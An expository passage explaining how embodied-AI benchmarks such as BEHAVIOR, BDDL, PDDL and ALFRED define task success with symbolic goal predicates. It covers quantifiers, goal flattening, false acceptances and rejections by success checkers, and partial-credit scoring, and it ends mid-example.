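# Symbolic goal predicates for tasks with many solutions in embodied simulation benchmarks

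## Why household tasks need goals with many acceptable end states

Researchers who train robots in simulated homes need an automatic way to decide whether a robot has finished its task. Many benchmarks use a goal predicate, a logical condition that is either true or false of the simulated world at any moment. Chores such as rinsing a mug, packing lunches or picking up toys can each end in a huge number of acceptable states, and the predicate must be true in all of them and false in every other state.

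Even a task as simple as putting two cups on a table has many end states that would satisfy the person who wanted them there. The condition "each cup is on the table" accepts them all. A goal that gives each cup a target pose, meaning a position and an orientation in the room, plus a tolerance, would reject almost all of them. Suppose the table top measures 1.2 by 0.8 metres and each cup must be within 5 centimetres of its target point. The tolerated disc covers roughly 0.8 per cent of the table, so a robot that sets each cup down at a random spot would get both within tolerance about once in 15,000 tries. If each handle must also point within 10 degrees of a target direction, the figure drops to about one in five million.

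If the tolerance is widened to a disc that reaches the corners of that table, about 40 per cent of the disc lies beyond the table's edge, so a check on horizontal position alone would accept a cup on the floor. Adding a height check rules out the floor. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for a standard task in which an agent brings a room into a specified state, points out that simple thresholds can work well. It argues that in a scene with few objects, a cup that must sit a few millimetres above the table top may have nowhere to rest except on a saucer. One of the paper's test scenes gives every grocery item the same target, the whole volume above a shelf. But at that point the target pose has become the statement that the groceries are on the shelf, written in coordinates. Those coordinates work for only one room, because the furniture in another kitchen stands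 in different places.

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021) built *BEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of 100 household activities, around that objection. They define an activity as a set of possible start states and a set of goal states, any of which the agent may finish in. Definitions tied to particular scenes or poses, they write, are far more specific than the way people think of the same chores. They include the Rearrangement proposal in this criticism, which seems only half fair. In that proposal, Batra and colleagues also write the goal as a set of acceptable states, observe that a book may go anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase, and allow goals of the form on(plate1, table1). The main difference is what a state contains. Batra and colleagues restrict themselves to rigid and jointed objects and leave out boiling water and chopping onions. BEHAVIOR also tracks temperature,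 wetness and cleanliness, because most household activities change more than the positions of things, and a target pose cannot express, for example, that an apple is cooked.

### States, relations and five logical words

A state is the complete record of the simulated world at one moment: the pose of every object, the angle of every hinge and, in simulators that model them, temperatures, wetness and stains. A relation is a single named test on one or two objects, such as cooked(apple) or on(cup1, table). Grounding is the computation that turns simulated positions, contacts and temperatures into the truth value of a relation. (Usage varies. Srivastava and colleagues call the single test a predicate, while Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, use "goal predicate" for the whole check on the final state. The word "relation"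 keeps the small test apart from the whole.)

A literal is a relation applied to particular objects, or its negation. For example, on(cup1, table) and "not on(cup1, floor)" are both literals.

Five words are enough to build most goals out of literals, and each has a plain effect on the collection of states that make the formula true. "And" keeps only the states in which both parts hold. "Or" keeps the states in which at least one part holds. "Not" swaps the collection for everything outside it. The remaining two, "all" and "at least one", are quantifiers: they fix how many objects of a category must meet a condition, so that nobody has to name the objects one by one. For the cups the goal is

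∀ c ∈ Cups : on(c, table)

or in words, "for every cup c, c is on the table". In a kitchen with exactly two cups this comes to "on(cup1, table) and on(cup2, table)".

"At least one" works like a long "or" over the candidate objects. *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (2023) uses such formulas as success criteria for its Language Rearrangement tasks, and gives the example of an expression that is true when any apple is on top of the table. The task's author does not choose in advance which apple will make the expression true (the witness), so a robot that finds three apples in the kitchen may bring any of them.

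The formula for the cups contains no coordinates, and it is true in infinitely many states. It holds for every arrangement of the cups on the table, in any kitchen, wherever the chairs and curtains are.

### Accepted states and intended states

The accepted set, A, contains every state in which the goal predicate is true. The intended set, I, contains every state that the person who gave the instruction would consider the task done. A program can check whether a state belongs to A, but a person has to judge whether it belongs to I.

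Ideally, A and I are the same set. If a state is in A but not in I, the benchmark records a success when the task is not done, which is a false acceptance. If a state is in I but not in A, the benchmark records a failure when the task is done, which is a false rejection.

Suppose that the simulator counts a cup as on the table when the cup touches the table top from above. Four placements then cover the four possible combinations:

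| Placement of the cups | Intended? | Accepted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cups stand on the table, 30 cm apart | Yes | Yes | Correct success |
| Cup 1 stands on the table; the gripper still holds cup 2, with its base against the table top | No | Yes | False acceptance |
| Cup 1 stands on the table; cup 2 stands on a coaster on the table | Yes | No | False rejection |
| Cup 1 stands on the table; cup 2 lies on the floor | No | No | Correct failure |

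A looser test for "on", say that the cup be anywhere above the table top, would let the coaster through. It would also pass a cup that the gripper holds half a metre in the air. Changing the one test mostly trades one error for the other. To get both cases right, the goal needs the looser test and a further literal for each cup, that the gripper does not hold it. (A cup on a shelf that overhangs the table would still slip through.)

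Both errors occur in benchmarks that people use. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited three collections of simulated manipulation tasks. They examined the success checkers, the code that evaluates the goal predicate during an episode and records the verdict. In one task the robot must shake a bottle, but the checker records a success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 centimetres off the table. In another the robot must pick up two bottles, one with each arm, but the checker records a failure unless both bottles are also at the centre of the table. Song and colleagues call a false acceptance a phantom success and a false rejection a silent failure.

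Ordinary testing can miss such errors. RoboTwin 2.0, one of the three benchmarks in the audit, keeps a test configuration only if a scripted expert passes the checker on it. A pass shows that the checker accepts one good execution, but not whether it accepts other good executions or rejects bad ones.

The bottle example also shows that end states can't define every goal. A bottle looks the same before and after it is shaken, so no condition on final positions can distinguish a robot that shook it from one that didn't. The intended outcome of such an instruction is a property of the whole execution, so Song and colleagues apply both of their terms to executions.

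The formula also does not constrain anything it leaves out. A robot that knocks a plate to the floor on its way to the table still ends with two cups in place, and both literals are true. Batra and colleagues argue that a benchmark should not credit this, and propose a separate "do no harm" test, for instance that no object outside the task has moved by more than a set amount. An agent that fails this test scores zero. BEHAVIOR instead reports the disturbance as a secondary measure beside the success score, so the robot still succeeds despite the broken plate. Which choice is closer to the intended set depends on how much the person minds losing the plate, but it would usually be the stricter one.

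The set of end states that a task should accept has no exact boundary. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of household tasks with written instructions, had at least three people describe each demonstration in their own words, so several differently worded instructions share one goal condition. BEHAVIOR has two alternative definitions of every activity to reflect differences in how people understand the same chore. Song and colleagues leave the decision to a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene, and they count a defect only when the pictures make the disagreement clear. That rule is sensible for an audit, though it leaves borderline cases uncounted. Wan and colleagues regard a human verdict as the label closest to the intended task, but acknowledge that human verdicts are expensive and sometimes inconsistent. A rule written in advance is easy to apply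 repeatedly, but they consider it credible only where its criteria, state estimates and physical assumptions match the task.

### What happens in an episode

An episode is one attempt at one task. It begins with an instruction, such as ALFRED's "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", and a start state, which fixes where the robot and the objects are. A policy, which is a learned or programmed rule, then chooses each of the robot's actions based on what the robot observes.

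The policy and the success checker work from different information. In ALFRED, the policy receives only the view from the agent's camera, while the checker reads the simulator's record of where each object is and what has happened to it. Batra and colleagues define the task so that the experiment's designer has access to the set of acceptable states and the agent does not. They add that this is reasonable in simulation but may be infeasible on real hardware, where there is no exact record of the state. Wan and colleagues likewise list goal predicates as a method for simulation only.

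In the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, an episode ends at the first state the checker accepts, or fails if the time limit passes first. In ALFRED, the policy ends the episode by choosing a Stop action, though the simulator also cuts it off after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as bumping into a wall. Only the final state counts in ALFRED, and the potato task succeeds if any potato slice that has been heated is then on any counter top.

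Researchers compare policies mainly by their success rate, the share of episodes recorded as successes. In ALFRED's test rooms that were absent from the training data, none of the original baseline models exceeded 0.5 per cent, while five people who attempted 100 of the instructions with a keyboard and mouse reached 91 per cent. The checker therefore wrongly rejected at most nine of the 100 human attempts. The human success rate doesn't limit the number of false acceptances, since any number of the 91 recorded successes could be wrong.

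The effect of the two errors on the success rate is simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of episodes that fulfil the instruction, a the share of all episodes that are false acceptances, and r the share that are false rejections. Then

recorded success rate = p + a − r

Suppose 50 of 100 episodes fulfil the instruction, and the checker wrongly fails eight of those and wrongly passes eight of the others. The recorded success rate is still 50 per cent, which is correct even though sixteen verdicts are wrong. Song and colleagues found that such errors partly cancelled on RoboTwin 2.0. Both a and r also depend on the policy, because each policy reaches different states, so the same flawed checker can overstate one robot's success rate and understate another's.

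### From planning competitions to simulated kitchens

The notation is older than the simulators. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out the Planning Domain Definition Language for a competition between planners, programs that search for a sequence of symbolic actions leading from a given situation to a goal. In one of their examples a dictionary and a briefcase are at home, with a paycheck inside the briefcase. The owner would like to have the dictionary and the briefcase at work and leave the paycheck at home. The goal reads

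(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))

with B for the briefcase, D for the dictionary and P for the paycheck. Since moving the briefcase moves everything inside it, a successful plan has to take the paycheck out before the briefcase leaves. The goal contains no trace of that step. It describes the end, and the planner has to find the means. Goals in PDDL can also use "or", "not", "exists" and "forall", the same small vocabulary as above. For the next contest, the AIPS-2000 Planning Competition's *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* defined a solution as a series of actions that is feasible from the initial situation and leaves the goal true.

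A planner stores its state as a list of facts. A fact such as (at D office), meaning that the dictionary is at the office, is true because the initial list contains it or because an action's written effects add it, so the dictionary can't be partly delivered. A physics simulator stores positions and contacts instead, and a program has to compute the facts from them, a step called grounding. A planner's goal can therefore miss the intended outcome only because of how someone wrote the formula, while a simulator's goal can also miss it because of errors in the grounding.

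ALFRED (Shridhar et al., 2020) encoded the household in PDDL and used symbolic goals both to generate demonstrations with a planner and to judge whether learned agents left the simulator in a state that met the task's conditions. BEHAVIOR (2021) introduced the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL), which keeps PDDL's syntax for describing states but drops its symbolic actions. BEHAVIOR agents act through simulated physics, so a definition only needs to specify the activity's initial state and acceptable end states.

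## How BDDL writes a goal with quantifiers and pairings

A BDDL definition is a short text file that the simulator reads before an episode to set up the room. During the episode, the success checker uses the file's last few lines, the goal, to decide whether the robot has done the chore. The goal is the only place where the file's author can define success, so the end states a benchmark accepts depend largely on what the goal can express and how the program interprets it.

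### The parts of a problem file

Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Tasks*, the documentation for the current release, gives the full definition of a chore called assembling gift baskets. Four wicker baskets stand on a living-room floor. Two tables hold four candles, four butter cookies, four pieces of Swiss cheese and four bows, and each basket should end up with one of each. Here is the file cut down to the candles, with shorter names:

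```
(:objects
    basket_1 basket_2 basket_3 basket_4 - basket
    candle_1 candle_2 candle_3 candle_4 - candle
    floor_1 - floor
    table_1 - table)
(:init
    (ontop basket_1 floor_1) ... (ontop candle_4 table_1)
    (inroom floor_1 living_room) (inroom table_1 living_room))
(:goal
    (forpairs (?basket - basket) (?candle - candle)
        (inside ?candle ?basket)))
```

The first part declares the objects. In the real file, the first candle is named candle.n.01_1. The text before the underscore refers to an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and the final number distinguishes the four candles. The word after the hyphen is the object's category, or type, which limits how the file can describe the object. For example, a definition can describe an apple as cooked or sliced, but not as switched on. A category can also be broad. If a file declares a fruit,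 the simulator may supply an apple, a banana or an orange.

The second part is the initial condition, which contains only literals about named objects. The relation inroom identifies furniture that must already be in the scene, such as a table in the living room. Relations such as ontop and inside specify where the simulator should put smaller objects. For a literal such as "not cooked(chicken)", the simulator gives the chicken a temperature at which it counts as raw. BDDL leaves facts missing from the initial condition open, whereas PDDL treats them as false. The file puts the candles on the table, but the simulator picks the spots, so one definition can produce any number of different start states. Each start state is an instance of the activity.

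The third part is the goal, the only part that can contain quantifiers. A name ending in a number refers to one particular object, and a name without a number is a variable introduced by a quantifier. Many files put a question mark before both kinds of name in the goal, so the number is a more reliable way to tell them apart. To test the goal, the checker breaks the formula down into single relations on particular objects, gets the truth value of each from the simulator, and combines the values with the logical operators. Besides "and", "or" and "not", BDDL has "if" and "if and only if". An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so "if the lamp is on, the curtain is closed" is true in every state in which the lamp is off.

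### A start and a goal, but no actions

BDDL leaves out PDDL's actions, so its domain file, which all activities share, lists only the relations and categories that a definition may use. Stanford's *The BEHAVIOR Dataset of Activity Definitions and BDDL* points out that the lack of actions makes the language unsuitable for symbolic planning. A BDDL file would give a planner a start and a goal, but someone would first have to write the actions that lead from one to the other.

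The README that Stanford publishes with the BDDL code calls the language "entirely process-agnostic", meaning that a definition specifies the state to reach but not the method. In its pool-cleaning example, a stained pool, a scrub brush and some detergent start on the garage floor. The goal has four literals: the pool is on the floor, the pool is not stained, the brush is on the shelf, and the detergent is on the floor. The robot has to put the brush on the shelf, but no literal requires it to scrub with the brush first, so any other way the simulator offers to remove the stains also counts.

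Two of the four literals are true before the robot moves, since the pool and the detergent start on the floor. They still constrain the robot, because if it picks up the detergent, it has to put it back on the floor. A BDDL goal only describes the end state, so it can't require a step that leaves no trace there, such as shaking a bottle.

### Five quantifiers and what each one counts

Srivastava and colleagues note that ordinary logic, with "all" and "at least one", would be enough for household goals. They added three more quantifiers because the people who write the definitions have no training in logic. The additions also save a lot of writing. For example, "each basket gets its own candle", spelled out for four baskets and four candles, is an "or" over 24 ways of matching candles to baskets.

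| Quantifier | The condition must hold for | Example | Smallest ways to satisfy it | Literals in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forall | every object of a category | four apples | 1 | 4 |
| exists | at least one object of a category | four apples | 4 | 1 |
| for_n | at least n objects of a category | n = 2, four apples | 6 | 2 |
| for_pairs | the pairs of some one-to-one matching that uses every object of at least one of two categories | three apples, two baskets | 6 | 2 |
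| for_n_pairs | at least n pairs, with no object in more than one pair | n = 2, three apples, three baskets | 18 | 2 |

Files in the current release write for_pairs as forpairs, but it's the same quantifier.

The quantifier for_n requires at least n objects to meet a condition. If the goal is to have two of four apples on the table, a robot can choose any of six pairs, and it also succeeds if it brings three apples or all four. To require exactly two, the goal needs a second condition that rules out three or more.

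For_pairs needs more care. If the smaller category has a objects and the larger has b, the number of possible matchings is

b! / (b − a)!

Three apples and two baskets give 3 × 2 = 6 matchings, because basket 1 can take any of the three apples and basket 2 either of the remaining two. Every matching leaves one apple over. The goal does not constrain that apple, so it can stay in the refrigerator, lie on the floor or share a basket with another apple.

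The line requires a partner for every object in whichever category has fewer objects. If there are more apples than baskets, every basket must get an apple, and if there are more baskets, every apple must get its own basket. A reader has to check the object list to know which applies. Stanford's *packing meal for delivery 0* pairs hamburgers with sacks this way, then uses forall to put every sack in a backpack. If a version of that task had fewer hamburgers than sacks, the robot would have to pack the empty sacks too.

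The matching matters most for relations that one object can have to several others at once. Suppose four bowls of salad surround a single pretzel, while three other pretzels lie at the far end of the table. "Every salad is next to some pretzel" is true, but for_pairs is false because each salad needs its own pretzel. The matching matters less for "inside", since a candle is normally in one basket at a time, but it still requires each candle to have its own basket. The gift-basket documentation paraphrases its condition as all candles ending up inside wicker baskets, which is weaker than the formula because four candles in one basket would satisfy the paraphrase but not the goal.

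Each quantifier is also evaluated independently of the others. The gift-basket goal has four for_pairs quantifiers, one for each kind of item. Because there are four baskets and four of each item, every basket must end up with exactly one of each. If there were only two candles and two cookies, the goal could be met with the candles in baskets 1 and 2 and the cookies in baskets 3 and 4, so that no basket had both.

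The same applies to `exists`. The goal in Stanford's *laying out a feast 0* contains one `exists` for a piece of lamb and another for a potato. Any platter will do for each, so the two foods can be on the same platter or different ones. To require a shared platter, an author would have to put both literals inside a single `exists`.

Srivastava and colleagues define `forall` and the other quantifiers over "instances" of a category, which could mean every candle in the house or only the candles that the file declares. The software's structure suggests the second reading. According to the README, the program first extracts the names in the file, a collection called the scope, and the simulator then attaches an actual object to each name. The function that builds the goal receives this scope but no separate list of everything in the scene. The code documented in Stanford's *bddl utils*, for the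 simulator that BEHAVIOR now uses, likewise ties each declared name to a single object or substance.

If the quantifiers cover only the objects in the scope passed to them, a fifth candle on the mantelpiece is not part of the goal. "All candles" would not include it, and a robot that packed it in place of one of the four declared candles would fail. That seems harsh if the candles look alike, since the person who wanted the baskets probably wouldn't mind. But this restriction keeps the goal from changing with the decorations in a scene.

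### Flattening a goal into options

A formula such as "for every toy, the toy is in the box" reads the same in every room. But it does not show how much there is to do, which depends on the number of toys. To find that out, BEHAVIOR's software rewrites the goal for the objects at hand, a step that Srivastava and colleagues call flattening. The output is a list of goal options, each of which is a plain list of literals:

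goal = C₁ or C₂ or C₃ …, where each Cᵢ = literal and literal and literal …

The goal is true exactly when every literal in at least one option is true.

One can work out the options from the innermost part of the formula outward. A single literal has one option, containing only that literal. "Or" and "exists" collect the options of their parts, so the numbers of options add. "And" and "forall" join one option from each part, so the numbers of options multiply, and the length of each combined option is the sum of the lengths of the options joined. "For_n" chooses n objects and "for_pairs" chooses a matching, and both then join the chosen parts as "and" does.

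The software lists only the smallest sets of literals that satisfy each part of the goal. If the goal requires two of four apples, it lists six options with two literals each. Srivastava and colleagues write that this loses no solutions, which is right in principle because a state with three apples in place already satisfies some of the two-apple options.

The number of options grows quickly, though. In the gift-basket task, the four items of each kind can be paired with the four baskets in 4! = 24 ways. With four kinds of item, the goal has 24⁴ = 331,776 options, each containing 16 literals. These are a small fraction of the roughly 4.3 billion ways to distribute 16 items over four baskets, so a robot that put every item into a random basket would succeed about once in 13,000 tries. With eight baskets and eight of each item, the number of options would exceed 2 × 10¹⁸.

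No computer can write out a list that long, and according to the README, the software returns only a subset of the solutions when there are too many. The claim that flattening loses nothing is therefore false in practice for large goals. The missing solutions don't affect the verdict on success, because the checker can evaluate the original formula directly, without the list. They can affect measures calculated from the options, including the Q score for partial credit.

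Srivastava and colleagues also use the options to measure the size of a task. The activity volume is the number of literals in the shortest option:

volume = minᵢ |Cᵢ|

The goal of putting N toys into a box has a single option with N literals, so its volume is N. When a goal's options differ in length, its volume is the number of literals in the shortest one. For example, the goal "the cup is in the dishwasher, or the cup is clean and in the cupboard" has one option with one literal and another with two, so its volume is 1.

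In the original benchmark, volumes range from 1 to 25, but they are a poor measure of effort. Vacuuming the floors and cleaning the bathtub each have a volume of 1, yet the robot has to clean a large surface to make that one literal true. Volume also includes literals that are already true at the start, such as the detergent being on the garage floor.

### Sausages on one tray, cherries on the other

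Srivastava and colleagues give a definition of serving hors d'oeuvres that is small enough to flatten by hand. Two trays stand on a kitchen counter, two sausages are in the oven, and two cherries are in the refrigerator. The sausages should go on one tray and the cherries on the other. The formula below is a reconstruction of their goal, and it assumes that the condition for the cherry tray mirrors the condition for the sausage tray:

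∃ t : (∀ s : on(s, t)) and (∀ c : not on(c, t))

and

∃ u : (∀ c : on(c, u)) and (∀ s : not on(s, u))

Here t and u stand for trays, s for sausages and c for cherries. The goal is met when some tray holds every sausage and no cherry, and some tray holds every cherry and no sausage. The final "not" depends most on the assumption, but the reconstruction is fairly safe because without that "not", both sausages would have to lie on both trays at once.

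The order of the quantifiers changes which solutions satisfy the goal. With two sausages and two trays, "some tray holds every sausage" means that the sausages share a tray, which allows two solutions. "Every sausage is on some tray" also allows them to be on different trays, for a total of four solutions.

Each half of the goal has two options, one for each tray, with four literals per option. Joining the halves with "and" gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of eight literals:

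| Tray for the sausages (t) | Tray for the cherries (u) | Can all eight literals be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Tray 1 | Tray 1 | No: each cherry must be both on and not on tray 1, and so must each sausage |
| Tray 1 | Tray 2 | Yes |
| Tray 2 | Tray 1 | Yes |
| Tray 2 | Tray 2 | No: the same contradiction on tray 2 |

In full, the option in the second row is:

- on(sausage1, tray1)
- on(sausage2, tray1)
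- not on(cherry1, tray1)
- not on(cherry2, tray1)
- on(cherry1, tray2)
- on(cherry2, tray2)
- not on(sausage1, tray2)
- not on(sausage2, tray2)

The third row gives the same list with the trays swapped. These are the two valid options, and the volume is 8.

The negative literals force the sausages and cherries onto different trays. Without them, the goal would be "some tray holds every sausage, and some tray holds every cherry". The same tray could then satisfy both exists clauses, so all four combinations would be possible, including the two contradictory ones, in which the robot puts everything on one tray. Once the foods are on separate trays, the negative literals add nothing, because a sausage on tray 1 is not also on tray 2.

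There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to distribute all four pieces of food across the two trays, and two of them satisfy the goal. In either case, the food can lie anywhere on its tray and at any angle, and the trays can be anywhere, since no literal constrains their location. The four negative literals in each valid option, which make up half of this task's volume, are already true at the start, when both trays are empty.

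### Who writes the definitions

Srivastava and colleagues wanted to keep their own idea of each chore out of the benchmark, so they hired freelancers in the United States to write the definitions. They found them through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, and didn't require any background in logic or computer science. They paid $15 per definition, which they estimated at roughly $20 to $30 an hour. That implies 30 to 45 minutes of work per definition.

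A writer began with the name of an activity. If the name lacked a quantity, the researchers added one, so "packing lunches" became "packing four lunches". The writer chose the relevant rooms and furniture, then picked smaller objects from a menu that the researchers had narrowed down with the help of how-to articles. The full catalogue was available if the menu lacked a needed object. Finally, the writer assembled the initial condition and the goal from coloured blocks in an interface built with Google's Blockly.

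The interface prevented several kinds of mistake. Each block offered only relations that suit the chosen object, so a writer couldn't specify a cooked table. The blocks translated automatically into correct BDDL, with no undefined variables or self-contradictory goals. A "Check feasibility" button tested whether the initial state could be created and the goal achieved in up to three simulated homes. Writers learned of any problems immediately and could change the definition. Srivastava and colleagues say that every finished definition is feasible in at least three of their scenes.

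These checks establish that the accepted set is not empty. They do not test whether it matches what the writer intended, so a goal that is far too easy also passes. The only safeguard against such a mismatch was the writer's own judgement, guided by instructions and an example.

Stanford's *Creating BEHAVIOR Activity Definitions in BDDL*, a guide for members of the public who want to add definitions, tells writers to make the initial state completely concrete and the goal "as general as possible". A general goal helps avoid false rejections because it allows solutions the writer never thought of, but it doesn't prevent false acceptances and may well encourage them. The public version of the tool also leaves feasibility to a separate step. It can produce correct BDDL for a definition that puts thirty watermelons in one cabinet, and the writer finds out that they don't fit only by trying to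 create the scene.

The crowdsourcing produced 200 definitions, two for each of the 100 activities, from which Srivastava and colleagues prepared 300 instances. Stanford's *serving_hors_d_oeuvres-0*, the version of the tray task in the current release, shows how much two readings of a chore can differ. It has no sausages or cherries, only one tray and four each of salads, pretzels, pieces of cheddar and sprigs of parsley. The goal is that the tray and all the pretzels are on the dining table, each salad is next to its own pretzel, and each piece of cheddar has its own sprig of parsley on top.

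This goal has 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 literals and 24 × 24 = 576 options. The pretzels start on the table, so four literals are already true at the start. No literal requires any food to be on the tray or the cheese to be out of the refrigerator. Someone who serves snacks would probably recognise the sausage-and-cherry version more easily, though both are valid BDDL.

The second definition of each activity may have had little effect on experiments because, according to a comment in the README, users of the 100-activity benchmark should always select definition 0.

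### From 100 activities to 1,000

The original benchmark is now called BEHAVIOR-100. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) expanded it tenfold and changed how the activities were chosen. For BEHAVIOR-100, the researchers had selected chores from the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spend their days. For BEHAVIOR-1K, they asked 1,461 people to rate on a ten-point scale how much they would like a robot to do various activities, and collected fifty ratings for each of about 2,000 activities. Tedious work such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest, and games ranked near the bottom. The new set contains the 909 activities with the highest ratings and 91 from BEHAVIOR-100.

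BEHAVIOR-1K uses the same language as BEHAVIOR-100, and laypeople again wrote the definitions, but its goals can refer to a wider range of things. BEHAVIOR-100 has 15 scenes, all houses, and 391 object categories. Li and colleagues report 50 scenes, including restaurants, offices, gardens and shops, with more than 1,900 object categories and over 9,000 object models. They also built a new simulator, OmniGibson, because the old one could not handle liquids, cloth or mixtures. A BEHAVIOR-1K goal can therefore require a cloth to be folded, which no BEHAVIOR-100 goal could.

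Some objects in these goals don't exist when the episode begins. The benchmark has rules that turn certain ingredients into a product, such as tomatoes and salt into a sauce. A definition can declare the sauce in advance, but in OmniGibson the name doesn't refer to any object until the sauce exists.

The definitions rely on a large collection of facts about objects, such as which ones can be cooked or sliced, the temperature at which an apple counts as cooked, and that removing rust takes sandpaper. Crowdworkers, students and the language model GPT-3 linked objects to the states they can have, and annotators and researchers wrote the rules for turning one thing into another. Five people with experience in machine-learning annotation then reviewed a sample of every kind of entry and approved more than 96.8 per cent. This result is more reassuring about the facts than about the goals, because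 a definition can use correct facts about every object and still describe the wrong outcome. Even an error rate of 3 per cent would leave 30 of the 1,000 definitions faulty.

The current release contains definitions of all 1,000 activities and one fixed instance of each. Stanford's documentation recommends using these instances to compare robots, so that every robot starts from the same state. The simulator can also create new instances with different object models, positions and sometimes kinds of object. This can fail if a scene lacks a suitable room or object, or if the objects don't physically fit. The hors d'oeuvres task, for example, needs a kitchen and a dining room. According to the release's listing, only 14 of 51 scenes have both, and six of those are restaurants.

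## Goal conditions in ALFRED, LIBERO and PARTNR

BDDL lets an author write a separate formula for every chore. ALFRED has seven formulas, and each task is one of them with the blanks filled in. LIBERO's goals usually name individual objects, while PARTNR's can also specify the order of events and whether the same object must be involved in each. These choices determine which mug, shelf or potato slice counts towards success.

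### Seven formulas with blanks

An ALFRED task consists of up to five values: a task type, a room, the class of object to pick up, the class of destination and, for one task type, the class of a second object that holds the first. None of these values refers to an individual object. For example, one task is Heat & Place, kitchen 8, potato, counter top. Shridhar and colleagues combine 58 object classes, 26 classes of destination and 120 rooms into 2,685 such tasks.

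| Task type | One annotator's instruction | End state it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | "Put the watch on the coffee table" | A watch is on a coffee table |
| Stack & Place | "Put a bowl with a spoon in it on the table" | A spoon is in a bowl, and that bowl is on a table |
| Pick Two & Place | "Put two pencils in a drawer" | Two pencils are in a drawer |
| Clean & Place | "Put a clean rag on the top shelf of a barred rack" | A clean rag is on the rack |
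| Heat & Place | "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter" | A heated potato slice is on a counter top |
| Cool & Place | "Put a chilled slice of lettuce on the counter" | A cooled lettuce slice is on a counter top |
| Examine in Light | "Examine a book with a lamp" | The robot holds a book, and a lamp is on |

The paper gives the full condition only for Heat & Place. The other entries in the last column follow from each type's blanks and its demonstration. Examine in Light has no destination. In its demonstration, the robot picks up a book from a bed, walks to the night stand and switches on the lamp. Another annotator described the same video as reading a book by lamp light, although the robot does not read the book.

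A program picks the values in the goal condition before the planner produces a demonstration. Annotators describe the video only afterwards, so their wording can't change the condition. For the rag demonstration, one annotator wrote the summary "Clean a red cloth" and mentioned the drying rack only in the step-by-step instructions. Another specified the top shelf. The condition is the same for both, and it identifies the destination only by class, so it can't require the top shelf.

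### Four conditions for a hot potato slice

For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", Shridhar and colleagues list four goal conditions. With s standing for any potato slice and k for any counter top, they are:

1. a potato is in slices
2. ∃ s : heated(s)
3. ∃ s, k : on(s, k)
4. ∃ s, k : heated(s) and on(s, k)

The fourth condition can't be true unless the other three are, so it alone decides whether the task succeeds. The task still succeeds if the robot heats only one slice, uses the nearest counter and drops the knife on the floor.

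ALFRED has two measures of success. Task success is 1 if all the conditions are true at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success is the share of conditions that are true at that point, averaged over episodes. The first three conditions matter only for this second measure:

| Final state | Conditions met | Goal-condition success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slices lie on the dining table, all unheated | 1 | 25% | 0 |
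| An unheated slice is on the counter | 1 and 3 | 50% | 0 |
| A heated slice is still in the microwave, and an unheated one is on the counter | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 0 |
| A heated slice is on the counter | All four | 100% | 1 |

The second row is the paper's own example. A robot would presumably also score 50 per cent if it sliced a potato that was already on a counter and then stopped, because the slices would be on the counter too.

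Tasks have 2.55 conditions on average, so partial credit comes in large steps. The human participants completed 91 per cent of their tasks and scored 94.5 per cent on goal conditions, so their failed attempts must have met about 39 per cent of the conditions on average. In test rooms that also appear in the training data, the best baseline model completed 4.0 per cent of tasks and scored 9.4 per cent on goal conditions, so it met under 6 per cent of the conditions on average in its failed episodes.

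Low partial scores can be very weak evidence that a model followed its instructions. In unfamiliar rooms, a model given no instructions met 6.6 per cent of the conditions, while the basic model with instructions met 7.1 per cent. Shridhar and colleagues explain that the model without instructions completes some conditions by handling objects familiar from training, so small differences on this measure seem unreliable.

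Both measures also have a version that penalises long routes:

weighted score = score × L* / max(L*, L)

L is the number of actions the robot took, and L* is the number in the planner's demonstration. A robot that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration to succeed gets half the credit, and one that takes fewer gets no bonus. The human success rate drops from 91.0 to 85.8 per cent under this weighting.

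### What clean, heated and cooled can mean

In ALFRED's demonstrations, the robot heats food in a microwave, cools it in a refrigerator and cleans things in a sink with the tap running. A heated slice meets the paper's definition of success if it "has changed to the *heated* state". ALFRED doesn't define this state further or specify whether a slice can lose it.

AI2-THOR, the simulator ALFRED runs on, keeps more than one record that a success checker could use to tell whether an object has been heated. ALFRED's code requires version 2.1.0, according to Shridhar and colleagues, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) documents that version in *Material Properties*. In that version, every object has a temperature of hot, cold or room temperature, which changes with its surroundings. For example, an object on a lit stove burner becomes hot. But Ai2's *actionable properties* describes "cooked"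 as a one-way change that only a reset of the whole scene can undo. A success checker could instead keep its own list, adding the objects inside the microwave when it runs.

All three records agree if the robot heats a slice and carries it straight to the counter. They disagree if the robot leaves the heated slice in the refrigerator for a while before putting it on the counter. A test of the current temperature would reject the cold slice, but a permanent "cooked" flag or a list of past events would accept it. The phrase "has changed to" fits a lasting record better than a temperature reading, and a lasting record would give a false acceptance here for anyone who wanted the slice hot.

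"Clean" is similarly ambiguous. In AI2-THOR, certain objects can be dirty, and a dirty bowl becomes clean under a running tap. A test for "not dirty" would accept a mug that started the episode clean, while a test that uses a list of washed objects would reject that mug until the robot rinsed it. The list better matches the instruction "rinse off a mug", but it would cause false rejections for "put a clean mug in the coffee maker", where checking the mug's current state is more appropriate.

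BDDL avoids some of this by having separate relations for "hot" and "cooked". In Stanford's *cool cakes 0*, a fruitcake starts out hot in a switched-on oven, and it can stop being hot without becoming raw again. A task author still has to choose the right relation, but readers can see which one they chose in the formula.

### The mug by the sink

Suppose the instruction is "Rinse the mug by the sink and put it in the coffee maker". There are three dirty mugs in the kitchen: one by the sink, one on the table and one in a cupboard. The ALFRED task is Clean & Place with "mug" and "coffee maker" in the blanks, so the condition is:

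∃ m, k : clean(m) and in(m, k)

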